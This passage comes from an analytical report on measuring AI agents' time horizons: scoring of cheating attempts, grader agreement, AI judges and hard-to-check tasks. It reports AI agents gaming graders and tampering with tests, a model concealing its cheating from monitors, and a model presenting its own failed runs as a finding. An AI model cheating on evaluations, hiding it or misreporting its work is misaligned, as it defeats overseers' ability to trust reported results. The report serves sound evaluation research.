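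A hypothetical example shows how the way cheating is counted can widen the range of estimates. Suppose an agent honestly completes 90% of one-hour tasks. On 16-hour tasks, it honestly completes 40%, cheats in 35% of its attempts and fails the other 25%. Fitting METR's curve to the results at these two task lengths gives the following horizons.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Success rate on 16-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
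|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40% | 10 hours |
| Drop them | 62% | 34 hours |
| Count them as successes | 75% | 256 hours |

When cheating counts as success, the odds of success are 9 to 1 on one-hour tasks and 3 to 1 on 16-hour tasks. Making tasks 16 times longer divides the odds by only three, so the odds become even after another 16-fold increase in length, which puts the horizon at 256 hours. Counting cheating on long tasks as success both raises and flattens the curve, so it crosses 50% far beyond the longest task in the data. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, so its 270-hour figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is the same kind of extrapolation.

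Cheating that reviewers miss also raises the measured horizon, because it is still counted as success. If reviewers caught four-fifths of the invented agent's cheating, its horizon under the standard rule would be 14 hours instead of 10. If they caught half, it would be 25 hours. Flagging honest work by mistake lowers the horizon. If reviewers did this to a tenth of the honest solutions to 16-hour tasks, the horizon would drop to 9 hours.

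METR cannot count cheating it doesn't detect, and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed its misbehavior. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such behavior, but warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might have learned to evade monitoring. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report claiming that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If they do cheat less, the three treatments will give similar horizons again, but if they only hide it better, the standard rule will overstate their horizons and readers won't be able to tell from the published figures.

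Few other choices in the analysis change measured horizons as much as how cheating is scored. Counting cheating as success instead of failure more than doubles the reported horizon of GPT-5.4 and multiplies that of GPT-5.6 Sol by at least 24. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, that is equivalent to about five months of progress for GPT-5.4 and about 20 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By comparison, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in the curve fitting lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

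### What each treatment assumes

To measure ability, an evaluator would want to know how often the agent would have succeeded if it could not cheat. Let s be the share of attempts that it completes honestly, c the share in which it cheats, and r the proportion of those cheating attempts that it would otherwise have completed honestly. Its success rate without cheating would then be

s + c × r

Apart from errors in detecting cheating, the evaluator can observe s and c, but not r. Counting cheating as failure sets r to 0, and counting it as success sets r to 1. Dropping the attempts sets r to s/(1 − c), the success rate in the remaining attempts, which is 62% for the invented agent on 16-hour tasks. If the agent would have completed a quarter of the tasks on which it cheated without cheating, its horizon would be 15 hours, much closer to the 10 hours under the standard rule than to the 34 hours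 from dropping attempts.

An evaluator who wants to measure whether an agent does the work as asked does not need to know r. Someone who asks for a faster program and gets a tampered timer has received nothing useful, even if the agent could have written the faster program. This is the best argument for METR's standard rule.

As a measure of ability, however, the rule mixes what an agent can do with what it is inclined to do, and training can change the inclination a great deal. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a benchmark of tool use on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and a variant with further reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. Two equally able models that cheated at such different rates would get different time horizons. A developer could also raise a model's time horizon sharply by training it to stop cheating, without improving its programming ability.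 This is a serious drawback when evaluators want to know whether a model could be dangerous, because they would underestimate the ability of a model that cheats.

Counting cheating as success avoids that error, because it gives the highest success rate the runs could support. It also gives the same result as not checking for cheating. Finding an exploit can take skill as well. But the human baseline is the time people need to do the task honestly. If an agent finds a hidden answer to a 16-hour task in five minutes, its success is no evidence that it can do 16 hours of programming. The resulting time horizon measures how well the agent can get a high score in a particular test environment, and fixing one bug could change it.

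Dropping the cheating attempts is a compromise between counting them as successes and counting them as failures, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) uses a similar measure. The paper describes text games in which a program detects whether an agent has used any of a known set of exploits. Its "hack-free win rate" is the probability that the agent wins a game, given that it did not cheat in that game. This is a good measure of ability if the decision to cheat does not depend on how the game is going.

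An agent may well start honestly and cheat only when it gets stuck. Dropping the attempts in which it cheated would then overstate its ability, because the remaining attempts are the ones that went well. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* gives some reason to expect this, since agents often began to cheat only after playing several games with their memory intact. A long task gives an agent more time to get stuck and to discover how the grader works. But an agent might also cheat to save effort on tasks it could easily do, and dropping those attempts would understate its ability.

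Honest attempts at the same task give a better estimate of r than attempts at other tasks of the same length. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts at a task in METR's data usually all succeed or all fail, so if an agent solves a task honestly in two attempts and cheats in four, it would probably have solved the task honestly in those four too. This method does not help with the long tasks for which GPT-5.6 Sol has no usable attempts, and those tasks matter most for its horizon.

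### Running the tasks again

The more direct way to estimate r is to run the task again after removing the opportunity or the reason to cheat. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the instructions can influence how often agents cheat. Some agents may not realise that a shortcut is forbidden, and rerunning the task with a clearer instruction would test whether they can do it without the shortcut.

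Rerunning the task under the same conditions until the agent does not cheat would introduce the same bias as dropping the attempts in which it cheated. Either way, the evaluator keeps only attempts in which the agent stayed honest, perhaps because it never got stuck. Repairing the bug that the agent exploited is more informative, since the agent then has to solve the task or fail. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that evaluators report whether cheating persists after such a repair, along with the rule they used to judge exploits, the number of runs, and whether the agent could inspect the tests.

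New runs take time, since METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation. They can also make comparisons harder, because a model that gets clearer instructions or repaired tasks is not evaluated on quite the same test as earlier models. METR would have to rerun at least some older models to tell how much of a higher horizon came from the changes. A strongly worded warning against cheating might also make an agent avoid legitimate methods that resemble it.

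In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues describe the model capabilities that matter for AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. More long tasks would make time horizon estimates less sensitive to a single faulty task. If a suite has five tasks of a given length, one exploitable task accounts for 20% of the attempts at that length, but with 50 such tasks it accounts for only 2%. Adding tasks does not help if the agent cheats on the same share of the new ones. Researchers would still have to decide whether to count those attempts as successes, failures or missing data, and the choice could still change the measured horizon by a large factor.

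## Grading by professionals and how far graders agree

An agent gains little by tampering with a test program if a professional opens the finished work and judges it. People can also judge work for which nobody could write a test, such as a logo or a floor plan. But graders often disagree, and their verdicts depend on whether they are asked if the work is acceptable, if it is better than a person's, or how many requirements it meets.

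### Freelance projects judged as a client would judge them

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers who sold them samples of past work. The projects cover fields including architecture, game development, product design, video and audio. Each comes with a written brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered. The agent gets the brief and the input files, and cannot ask questions.

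Evaluators then compare the agent's work with the professional's on a three-point scale. The lowest grade means a reasonable client would not accept the work. The middle grade means the client would accept it and it meets the brief as well as the professional's version. The top grade means the client would accept it and it is better overall than the professional's version. The middle and top grades count as success. Three evaluators grade each project independently, and the majority decides.

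Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but some design work met the checklist and still looked unprofessional. So they asked evaluators for one overall judgment, and told them to forgive flaws in the agent's work if the professional's had similar ones. The grading was not blind, because evaluators knew which version was the professional's. Their training also covered common faults in AI work.

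In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Across all the agents' submissions, 46% were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, and 18% had corrupted or unusable files. In one typical failure, an agent submitted an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reported a score of 41.3% for that model, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

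These projects take people a median of 11.5 hours. If they all took that long, and success fell with length as it does on METR's curve with b = 0.86, a score of 41.3% would correspond to a 50% time horizon of about 7.6 hours. This conversion is rough because the overall score doesn't show how success varies with length. An agent may also fail at a video project for reasons that have little to do with its length.

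### Preferred work and acceptable work

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval uses a different criterion. Experts see a request and two or more unlabeled pieces of work, which they rank (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The 220 public tasks come from 44 occupations and take a professional almost seven hours on average. The team collected three attempts per task from each model and three expert verdicts per attempt, or nearly 2,000 comparisons per model. Removing the labels did not fully hide the source, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, equalling or beating the human work in 47.6% of comparisons.

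A score of 50% on such a test means that the model is about as good as the experts, whereas 50% on METR's tasks means that it completes half of them. Two equally skilled professionals would each win half of the comparisons between them, regardless of task length. Models' win rates on GDPval fall as tasks get longer, so an analyst could fit a curve and estimate a horizon, which would be the task length at which the model's work is as good as an expert's.

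Work can also lose a comparison and still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts re-examine tasks that GPT-5 had lost. About half of their ratings were "acceptable but subpar", meaning the work was usable but the human version was stronger. Another 29% were bad or catastrophic, and in the other 23% the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better. GPT-5's win rate was 39%. If all its winning work was usable and the re-examined losses were typical, about 80% of its work was usable.

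The choice between these criteria changes how much time the model is estimated to save. Experts needed 109 minutes on average to check a piece of work for the first time. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate that a professional who checks GPT-5's attempt, and redoes the task whenever graders would have preferred the human version, finishes 1.12 times as fast as one who works alone. If the professional redoes only the unusable work, the same formula gives a speedup of about 2.2 times.

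Graders' preferences also depend on presentation. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files had contained black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues told the model to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting, and gave it other advice on formatting and checking. The squares disappeared, and the instructions as a whole raised the model's win rate by five percentage points.

### High average scores and no finished tasks

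Epoch AI tests models on work that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades them by the standard it applies to employees. The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Yet Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

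One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows why a partial score can overstate the value of the work. In a pilot experiment on other language models, it set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not produce an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The criteria it met, such as running the experiment at all, are of little use to a reader who would draw a false conclusion from the results.

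*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers the November round, in which again none of six models met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, but both score zero under a pass-or-fail criterion.

An agent can average 82% and still pass almost no tasks if passing means meeting every requirement. Suppose a task has ten requirements and an agent meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others. It would meet all ten in 14% of attempts, while an agent that meets each requirement 65% of the time would do so in 1.3%. On 11 such tasks, the better agent would still have about a one in five chance of passing none.

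Real requirements differ in difficulty, which can make the gap larger. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. An agent that always meets the same eight requirements out of ten scores 80% on average and never finishes a task. The pass rate can also rise quickly near the top of the scale. In the simple calculation, raising the success rate on each requirement from 82% to 95% increases the share of finished tasks from 14% to 60%.

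The zero in October also partly reflects Epoch AI's choice of tasks. Hong and colleagues had already removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The result also depends on the standard used for grading. In the November round, two Claude models analysed a data center as well as a contractor would, but not to the standard of an employee.

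A completion rule can also require only the essential parts of a task. Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, ran models on 322 jobs that freelancers had already completed to a client's satisfaction. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You*, experts wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and classed them as critical, important, optional or pitfalls. A job counted as complete only if it met every critical and important criterion. If six of the ten requirements in the example above are essential, the agent that meets each requirement 82% of the time completes 30% of its tasks instead of 14%.

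### Correcting agreement for chance

All these scores depend on graders' verdicts, so it matters how often a second grader would agree. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict. Raw agreement can be high even when the verdicts have little to do with the work. For example, two reviewers who each reject 99% of submissions at random, without reading them, will agree about 98% of the time.

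Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is defined as

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

where A is the raw agreement and C is the agreement that would arise by chance if each grader kept the same overall acceptance rate but gave verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two reviewers each accept 68% of the changes they see, the rate at which METR's maintainers accepted golden patches. By chance, both would accept 46% of the changes (0.68 × 0.68) and both would reject 10% (0.32 × 0.32), so they would agree on 56%. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.54, which means their agreement beyond chance is a little over half of the maximum possible.

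Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of graders, even when each grader sees only some of the work. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. An analyst can also weight large disagreements more heavily than small ones. For example, on the scale that METR's maintainers used for their own project, graders who give 0.75 and 1 disagree about trivial blemishes, while graders who give 0 and 1 disagree about whether to rewrite the whole change. When there are only two possible verdicts, many cases, and equal acceptance rates among graders, alpha is nearly the same as kappa, so it would also be about 0.54 in the earlier example.

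### Published agreement figures

Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% raw agreement on whether an agent's work was acceptable. Because agents almost always failed, evaluators would agree about this often by chance. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree 95.1% of the time.

If the 5.6% disagreement rate refers to pass-or-fail verdicts, individual evaluators accepted more of the work on average than the 2.5% accepted in the final scores. Two evaluators can disagree only about work that one of them accepted, so to disagree about 5.6% of it, they must have accepted at least 2.8% each on average. The reliability of their verdicts depends heavily on how far above 2.8% that average was.

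| Share of work each evaluator accepts | Agreement by chance | Kappa at 94.4% agreement | Chance that a second evaluator accepts what the first accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 94.6% | −0.03 | 0% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.41 | 44% |
| 10% | 82.0% | 0.69 | 72% |

Mazeika and colleagues also used the majority of three verdicts and checked every accepted submission themselves, so false passes are probably rare. Two of them re-examined 50 randomly chosen projects and found no false fails, which puts the rate below 5.8% with 95% confidence. If evaluators had wrongly rejected 5.8% of the failing work, the best agent's true success rate would have been about 8% rather than the measured 2.5%.

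These checks give little evidence about the reliability of the 41.3% that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a year later. At that success rate, chance agreement is only about 52%, so raw agreement of 94.4% would be excellent. But Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as agents improved. In 2025, AI work often had obvious errors, and an evaluator needed only 11 minutes on average to judge it. Work close to the professional standard takes longer to judge, and graders are more likely to disagree about it.

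The same evaluators agreed much less when they had to say which of two agents had done better. They could pick either agent or call it a tie, and they gave the same answer 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance (a kappa of about 0.36). They chose opposite agents in only 5.9% of cases, so in most disagreements one evaluator picked an agent and the other called a tie.

GDPval's experts agreed 70.8% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict as 1 if the expert prefers the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the expert prefers the human's. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between two experts' scores, so a tie and a win count as half an agreement. Verdicts drawn at random from the same overall mix would agree at least 50% of the time by this measure. Corrected for chance, the experts' agreement is therefore at most about 0.42.

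Patwardhan and colleagues did not report kappa or alpha, which they considered less suitable for scores with a natural order. That objection is reasonable for the basic form of kappa, which treats a tie and a loss as equally far from a win. But weighted kappa and alpha can both account for the size of a disagreement.

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) does report alpha for a related judgment. Its 52 AI experts rated work tasks on how well current AI could automate them and how much human involvement they needed. At least two experts rated each task, and the researchers obtained further reviews to keep the ratings close together. Alpha was still only 0.54 for automation and 0.51 for human involvement. The experts rated descriptions of tasks, so these figures do not apply directly to grading finished work.

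| Judgment | Sample | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, acceptable or not | 240 projects, three evaluators each | 94.4% | Depends on evaluators' acceptance rate |
| Remote Labor Index, better of two agents | At least 10 projects per pair of agents | 56.9% | About 0.36 |
| GDPval, model against human | Up to 220 tasks, three experts per attempt | 70.8% | At most 0.42 |
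| *Future of Work with AI Agents*, potential for automation | 52 experts, at least two per task | Not given | 0.54 |

Only the last figure in the right-hand column was published; the other two are calculated from the raw agreement. No comparable figure can be calculated from METR's maintainer study, because the two scikit-learn maintainers split the changes between them and the other projects had one reviewer each.

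### What grader noise does to a time horizon

Suppose that every piece of work is really either good or bad, and that reviewers sometimes get it wrong. Let s be the share of good work that they accept and f the share of bad work that they accept. If the agent does good work with probability p(t) on tasks of length t, the measured success rate is

f + (s − f) × p(t)

The measured rate cannot rise above s, even on the easiest tasks, or fall below f, even on the hardest. Between these limits, the curve is flatter than the true one because a 10-point change in the quality of the agent's work moves the measured rate by less than 10 points. The table applies this to the earlier invented agent, whose true 50% horizon is 60 minutes (b = 0.86). The horizons are the points where the measured rate crosses 50% or 80%.

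| Reviewers' mistakes | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Reject 10% of good work and accept 10% of bad | 60 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Reject 20% of good work and accept 20% of bad | 60 minutes | none |
| Reject 32% of good work and accept 10% of bad | 24 minutes | none |
| Reject 32% of good work and accept no bad work | 18 minutes | none |

If graders reject good work at the same rate as they accept bad work, their mistakes don't change the 50% horizon, because the errors cancel when half the agent's work is good and half is bad. The same mistakes have a large effect on the 80% horizon. If graders reject a fifth or more of good work, no agent or person can have an 80% horizon.

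GDPval's agreement figure gives an idea of how large such errors can be. If each comparison has a right answer, there are no ties, and experts make mistakes independently and equally often in both directions, then experts who agree 70.8% of the time are each right about 82% of the time. With one such grader, the invented agent's measured 80% horizon would be just over one minute. The majority of three graders would be right 92% of the time, giving a measured horizon of about seven minutes, well short of the true 12.

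A panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. If three maintainers each accept 68% of good changes independently, their majority accepts 76%. If they all reject the same 32%, perhaps because they dislike the same coding style, the majority still accepts 68%. An evaluator needs several reviews of the same work to tell these cases apart.

### What the golden-baseline adjustment assumes

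METR's golden-baseline adjustment divides an agent's merge rate by the human rate of 0.68 to try to remove grader noise without knowing how reliable each verdict is. An agent must reach about 74% of the human rate (0.50 / 0.68) to get half of its work merged, but only half of the human rate to get an adjusted merge rate of 50%.

If maintainers accept 68% of the hypothetical agent's good work and none of its bad work, the adjustment raises its horizon from 18 minutes, based on the raw verdicts, to 60 minutes. Readers comparing two published horizons therefore need to know whether either includes this adjustment.

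A project that wants to know how many of an agent's changes will pass review should use the raw merge rate, because its reviewers will keep making the same mistakes. A forecaster comparing agents with people has more reason to adjust the rate for those mistakes, because reviewers also make them when judging people's work.

As an estimate of how much AI work is really good enough, the adjusted rate depends on three assumptions. All the golden patches must deserve to be merged, so that every rejection of one is a mistake. Maintainers must wrongly reject good AI work exactly as often as good human work. They must also never accept bad AI work. If they do, the correct formula is

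share of good work = (merge rate − f) / (s − f)

which reduces to METR's division when f is zero and s is 0.68.

METR's maintainers accepted about 40% of the AI changes that passed the tests. The share that deserved to be merged could be quite different, depending on which mistakes the maintainers made.

| Assumption about the maintainers | Share of passing AI changes that are good enough |
|---|---|
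| They made no mistakes | 40% |
| Half of the golden patches they rejected really fell short of the standard | 49% |
| They rejected 32% of good work and accepted 10% of bad | 52% |
| They rejected 32% of good work and accepted no bad (METR's adjustment) | 59% |
| They rejected 45% of good AI work because they disliked its style | 73% |

The maintainers may not have misjudged human and AI work equally often. Because the blinding was imperfect, they might have been quicker to approve golden patches they recognised, or searched harder for faults in code that looked AI-written. Either would make METR's adjusted figure too low. But they may have missed errors in AI code that looked tidy, and some golden patches may really have fallen short of present standards, either of which would make the figure too high.

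Adjusting Remote Labor Index scores would raise similar questions. An agent has to match the work of one particular professional, which a second freelancer given the same brief would not always do. If a second freelancer succeeded on 70% of the projects, Claude Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% would be 59% of the human rate. To measure the human rate, researchers would have to pay new freelancers to do the projects and mix their work with the agents', without telling evaluators which was which.

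### AI models as judges

Professional grading is slow and expensive. GDPval's experts took more than an hour per comparison, so nearly 2,000 comparisons for one model required about 2,000 hours of skilled work. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which compares two pieces of work as the experts do.

The AI grader agreed with an individual expert 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. The five-point gap understates how far the grader falls short, because experts make mistakes and even a perfect judge would sometimes disagree with them. Under the assumptions that put each expert's accuracy at 82%, a perfect judge would agree with an expert 82% of the time, and the AI grader is wrong in about 26% of comparisons, compared with 18% for one expert and 8% for a majority of three.

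These averages leave out 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader often could not judge them reliably. It had no internet access, could run only one programming language, and had trouble with sounds other than speech. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend using human experts to grade GDPval.

AI judges may also favor work like their own. The GPT-5 grader agreed with experts least when it assessed work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier research showing that models often prefer their own answers. Lower agreement alone does not prove favoritism, because experts also agreed less with each other about the work of strong models. However, Hong reports that in Epoch AI's November 2026 results, models preferred their own output to better work by people.

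This bias could distort a trend as well as a ranking. Suppose a company builds a judge from one of its own models and uses it to grade each new release. If later models write more like the judge, their scores will rise even if the quality of their work stays the same.

AI judges can agree with each other and still make such errors, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value of AI work per unit of energy, used language models to grade GDPval tasks with scoring rubrics. In a consistency check, it compared three small models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and each pair gave the same verdict in 72% to 77% of cases. That is slightly above the experts' 70.8%, though the two measures treat ties differently. Judges can also disagree sharply about how good work must be to pass, as Dan Luu found when he changed the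 judge for Senior SWE-Bench.

The available evidence does not support replacing professional reviewers with the AI judges of 2026. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues considered AI grading of their freelance projects infeasible, because an evaluator must open many kinds of files and inspect images, sound and 3D models. Models have improved a great deal since then, but Epoch AI still graded its November 2026 tests by hand. A judge that is somewhat harsh or lenient can still rank models correctly if it treats them all alike, but it changes their measured time horizons, which depend on the actual success rate at each task length.

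Evaluators could combine the two kinds of grading by having experts check a sample of the AI judge's verdicts. They could use the sample to estimate how often the judge accepts good work and how often it accepts bad work, then correct the remaining scores with the formula for the share of good work. The sample needs to cover both short and long tasks, since a judge may miss more errors in a week's work than in an hour's.

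The correction makes the measured success rate less precise. If a judge is right 74% of the time on both successful and failed runs, s − f is about 0.49, so the correction roughly doubles the random error. To match the precision of a perfect judge, the evaluator would need about four times as many tasks, plus enough expert reviews to measure the judge's error rates accurately.

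## Tasks that are easy to check compared with tasks that are hard to check

Evaluators mostly pay professionals to grade work that a program can't grade. Agents may also be worse at such work, and METR has compared their results on tasks that are easy and hard to check. In METR's study with maintainers, people re-graded changes already graded by automated tests. In the comparisons below, both the tasks and the grading differ, so either could cause a lower success rate.

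### Messier tasks in METR's first collection

Kwa and colleagues made the first comparison within the original collection by rating its HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features that often make real work harder than a benchmark problem. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has. A few features concern checking, such as whether the instructions leave out how the work will be scored and whether the agent lacks a way to test its own progress. Most concern other difficulties, such as mistakes the agent can't undo, a situation that changes while the agent works, or a need to coordinate with others in real time.

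To separate messiness from length, METR compared each task's actual success rate with the rate expected for its length. Each additional point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. On METR's curve with b = 0.86, a drop from 50% to 42% has the same effect as making the task almost one and a half times as long.

However, messiness did not seem to slow progress. Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into those shorter and longer than one hour, then compared messier with less messy tasks in each group. Models released between 2023 and 2025 improved at similar rates on messier and less messy tasks, with no plateau on the messier ones. This would happen if messiness divided every model's time horizon by about the same number.

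But even the messier tasks were not very messy. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. If each additional point cut the odds of success as much as the drop from 50% to 42% does, going from 3.2 to 9 would lower a 50% success rate to 13% and make the time horizon about nine times shorter. This is only a guess, because none of METR's tasks scored that high. The score also combines 16 features, so it can't show how much of the effect comes from the few that concern checking.

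### Horizons in other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to existing benchmarks from other fields, often with less detailed data on task lengths. In mid-2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, contest mathematics and competitive programming, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. On OSWorld and WebArena, where agents operate a computer or a website, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. If horizons double every four months, computer use is about two years behind. The horizon of Tesla's driving software grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

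Programs score the results in both mathematics and computer use, so checking explains little of the gap between them. The gap is more likely due to the models of 2025 often misreading the screen. Horizons can thus differ by a factor of 100 between kinds of tasks that are all easy to check. METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. When an agent does poorly on a hard-to-check task, the difficulty of checking may likewise have little to do with it.

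For some tasks, horizons can't be compared. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. If price is a reasonable guide to how long a job takes, success does not fall as these jobs get longer, and there is no meaningful job length at which the success rate crosses 50%.

### Longer tasks in the November 2026 update

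In METR's November 2026 update, time horizons on the longer tasks with checkable results kept growing exponentially, doubling about every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information in reporting that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Measuring them would mean paying several skilled people for a week or more per task, and some of those people would fail. If the estimates are all too long by the same factor, the horizons are too long by that factor but the doubling time is correct. If the error grows with task length, the doubling time is wrong too. For example, if a task that METR estimates to be ten times as long as another really takes only eight times as long, the true doubling time would be 4.0 months instead of 3.6.

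The random error in a doubling time understates this uncertainty, because adding more tasks with estimated times does not remove it. ErnestScribbler found robust doubling times, but they come from the older data, in which METR had timed people on most tasks, so they do not resolve this uncertainty.

### Designing evaluations and scoring arguments

The update also includes tasks that require judgment, such as designing evaluations for METR's own research. According to Newsroom America, METR's researchers considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Yet METR describes the performance of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if the bar marks a competent design and METR builds an evaluation only when the design is better than that.

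A pass-or-fail verdict can hide steady progress on such a task. Suppose researchers score designs from 0 to 10 and use only those that get at least 8. Designs from four successive models average 2, 4, 6 and 8, each with a standard deviation of 1. The share of usable designs is 0% for the first two models, 2% for the third and 50% for the fourth. Anyone who saw only these shares would think the first three models were about equally bad and be surprised by the fourth. METR's graded descriptions are therefore more informative about progress than the count of zero.

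The count of zero would also be more informative with a human comparison. METR's maintainers rejected a third of the golden patches, and researchers presumably also reject many of their colleagues' ideas for evaluations. A fair comparison would use skilled outsiders, since an employee knows which evaluations METR already has and what they miss.

In another judgment task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had used a task of this kind, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, as one of five in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). That task draws on a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. A program can easily mark such a task by comparing a model's ratings with existing ones, but no test or proof can settle how good a philosophical argument is, and the raters may disagree.

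Disagreement between human raters limits the score that even an excellent judge could get. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.5 and their errors are independent, a perfect judge's ratings would correlate at only about 0.71 with one person's. Averaging several people's ratings raises the limit. Whether a model falls short of human performance can therefore depend on whether the evaluator compares it with one person or a panel.

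Faisal notes that the update includes few judgment tasks, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve at them. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Estimating a time horizon requires many tasks of different lengths. A handful of judgment tasks can show that models do worse than people, but can't provide a reliable doubling time to compare with the 3.6 months.

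### Open-ended work in METR's other evaluations

METR saw a similar contrast when it tested individual models before release. In June 2026, it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve (METR, 2026). On a separate, more open-ended research task, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. An agent doesn't have to choose the measure of success when a task comes with a scoring function.

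METR's September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) included Sunlight, a task in which the agent does open-ended research and writes a report, and the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Strong results on the speedrun were a main reason METR (2026) concluded in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1, but only "on verifiable tasks". METR thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

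METR's first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, gives the broadest version of this finding. It covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to check, such as rebuilding an existing program, finding security weaknesses and making code run faster. Agents were significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of what an adversary would do.

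METR based this conclusion on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies, so it does not depend on a single task. But the tasks that agents did worse on were not grouped only by how hard they are to check. One of the eight challenges was to hack METR's own infrastructure, and it is usually clear whether an attacker got in. An agent may fail at this because it can't predict how a defender will react.

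### Training on rewards that a program can check

A common explanation for the contrast is how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behavior that earned high rewards more likely. For a programming task, a program can run tests on each attempt and return a reward almost at once. If the task is to design an evaluation, an expert would have to read each attempt. At an hour per attempt, grading a million attempts would take one person 500 years of full-time work. It can also take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice.

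If this explanation is right, benchmarks overstate general progress for a reason that better grading can't fix. The tasks that are easiest to put into a benchmark are also the easiest to train on, so models improve most on the work that researchers can most easily measure.

Some support comes from Epoch AI, which looked for recent acceleration in several measures of AI ability. It found acceleration in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code without external tools. Programs can check that work too, so being easy to check was evidently not enough. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of task. The evidence is thin, though, because only about a year of WeirdML results predate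 reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI also warns that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on hard-to-check work, which the three accelerating measures can't be used to test.

An early objection was that more reinforcement learning had not produced the jump some people expected. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonably compelling arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon on METR's tasks by then, largely because companies would greatly expand reinforcement learning. Companies did expand it, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. He estimated that the horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. This was faster progress, but there were no very large jumps, even on programming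 tasks that are easy to check.

That is evidence against a sudden leap, but it hardly counts against the weaker claim, since training could favor checkable work through steady gains over many releases. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart in February 2026, about half a year after the fast scenario's date, and its corrected estimate of that model's time horizon is about 12 hours.

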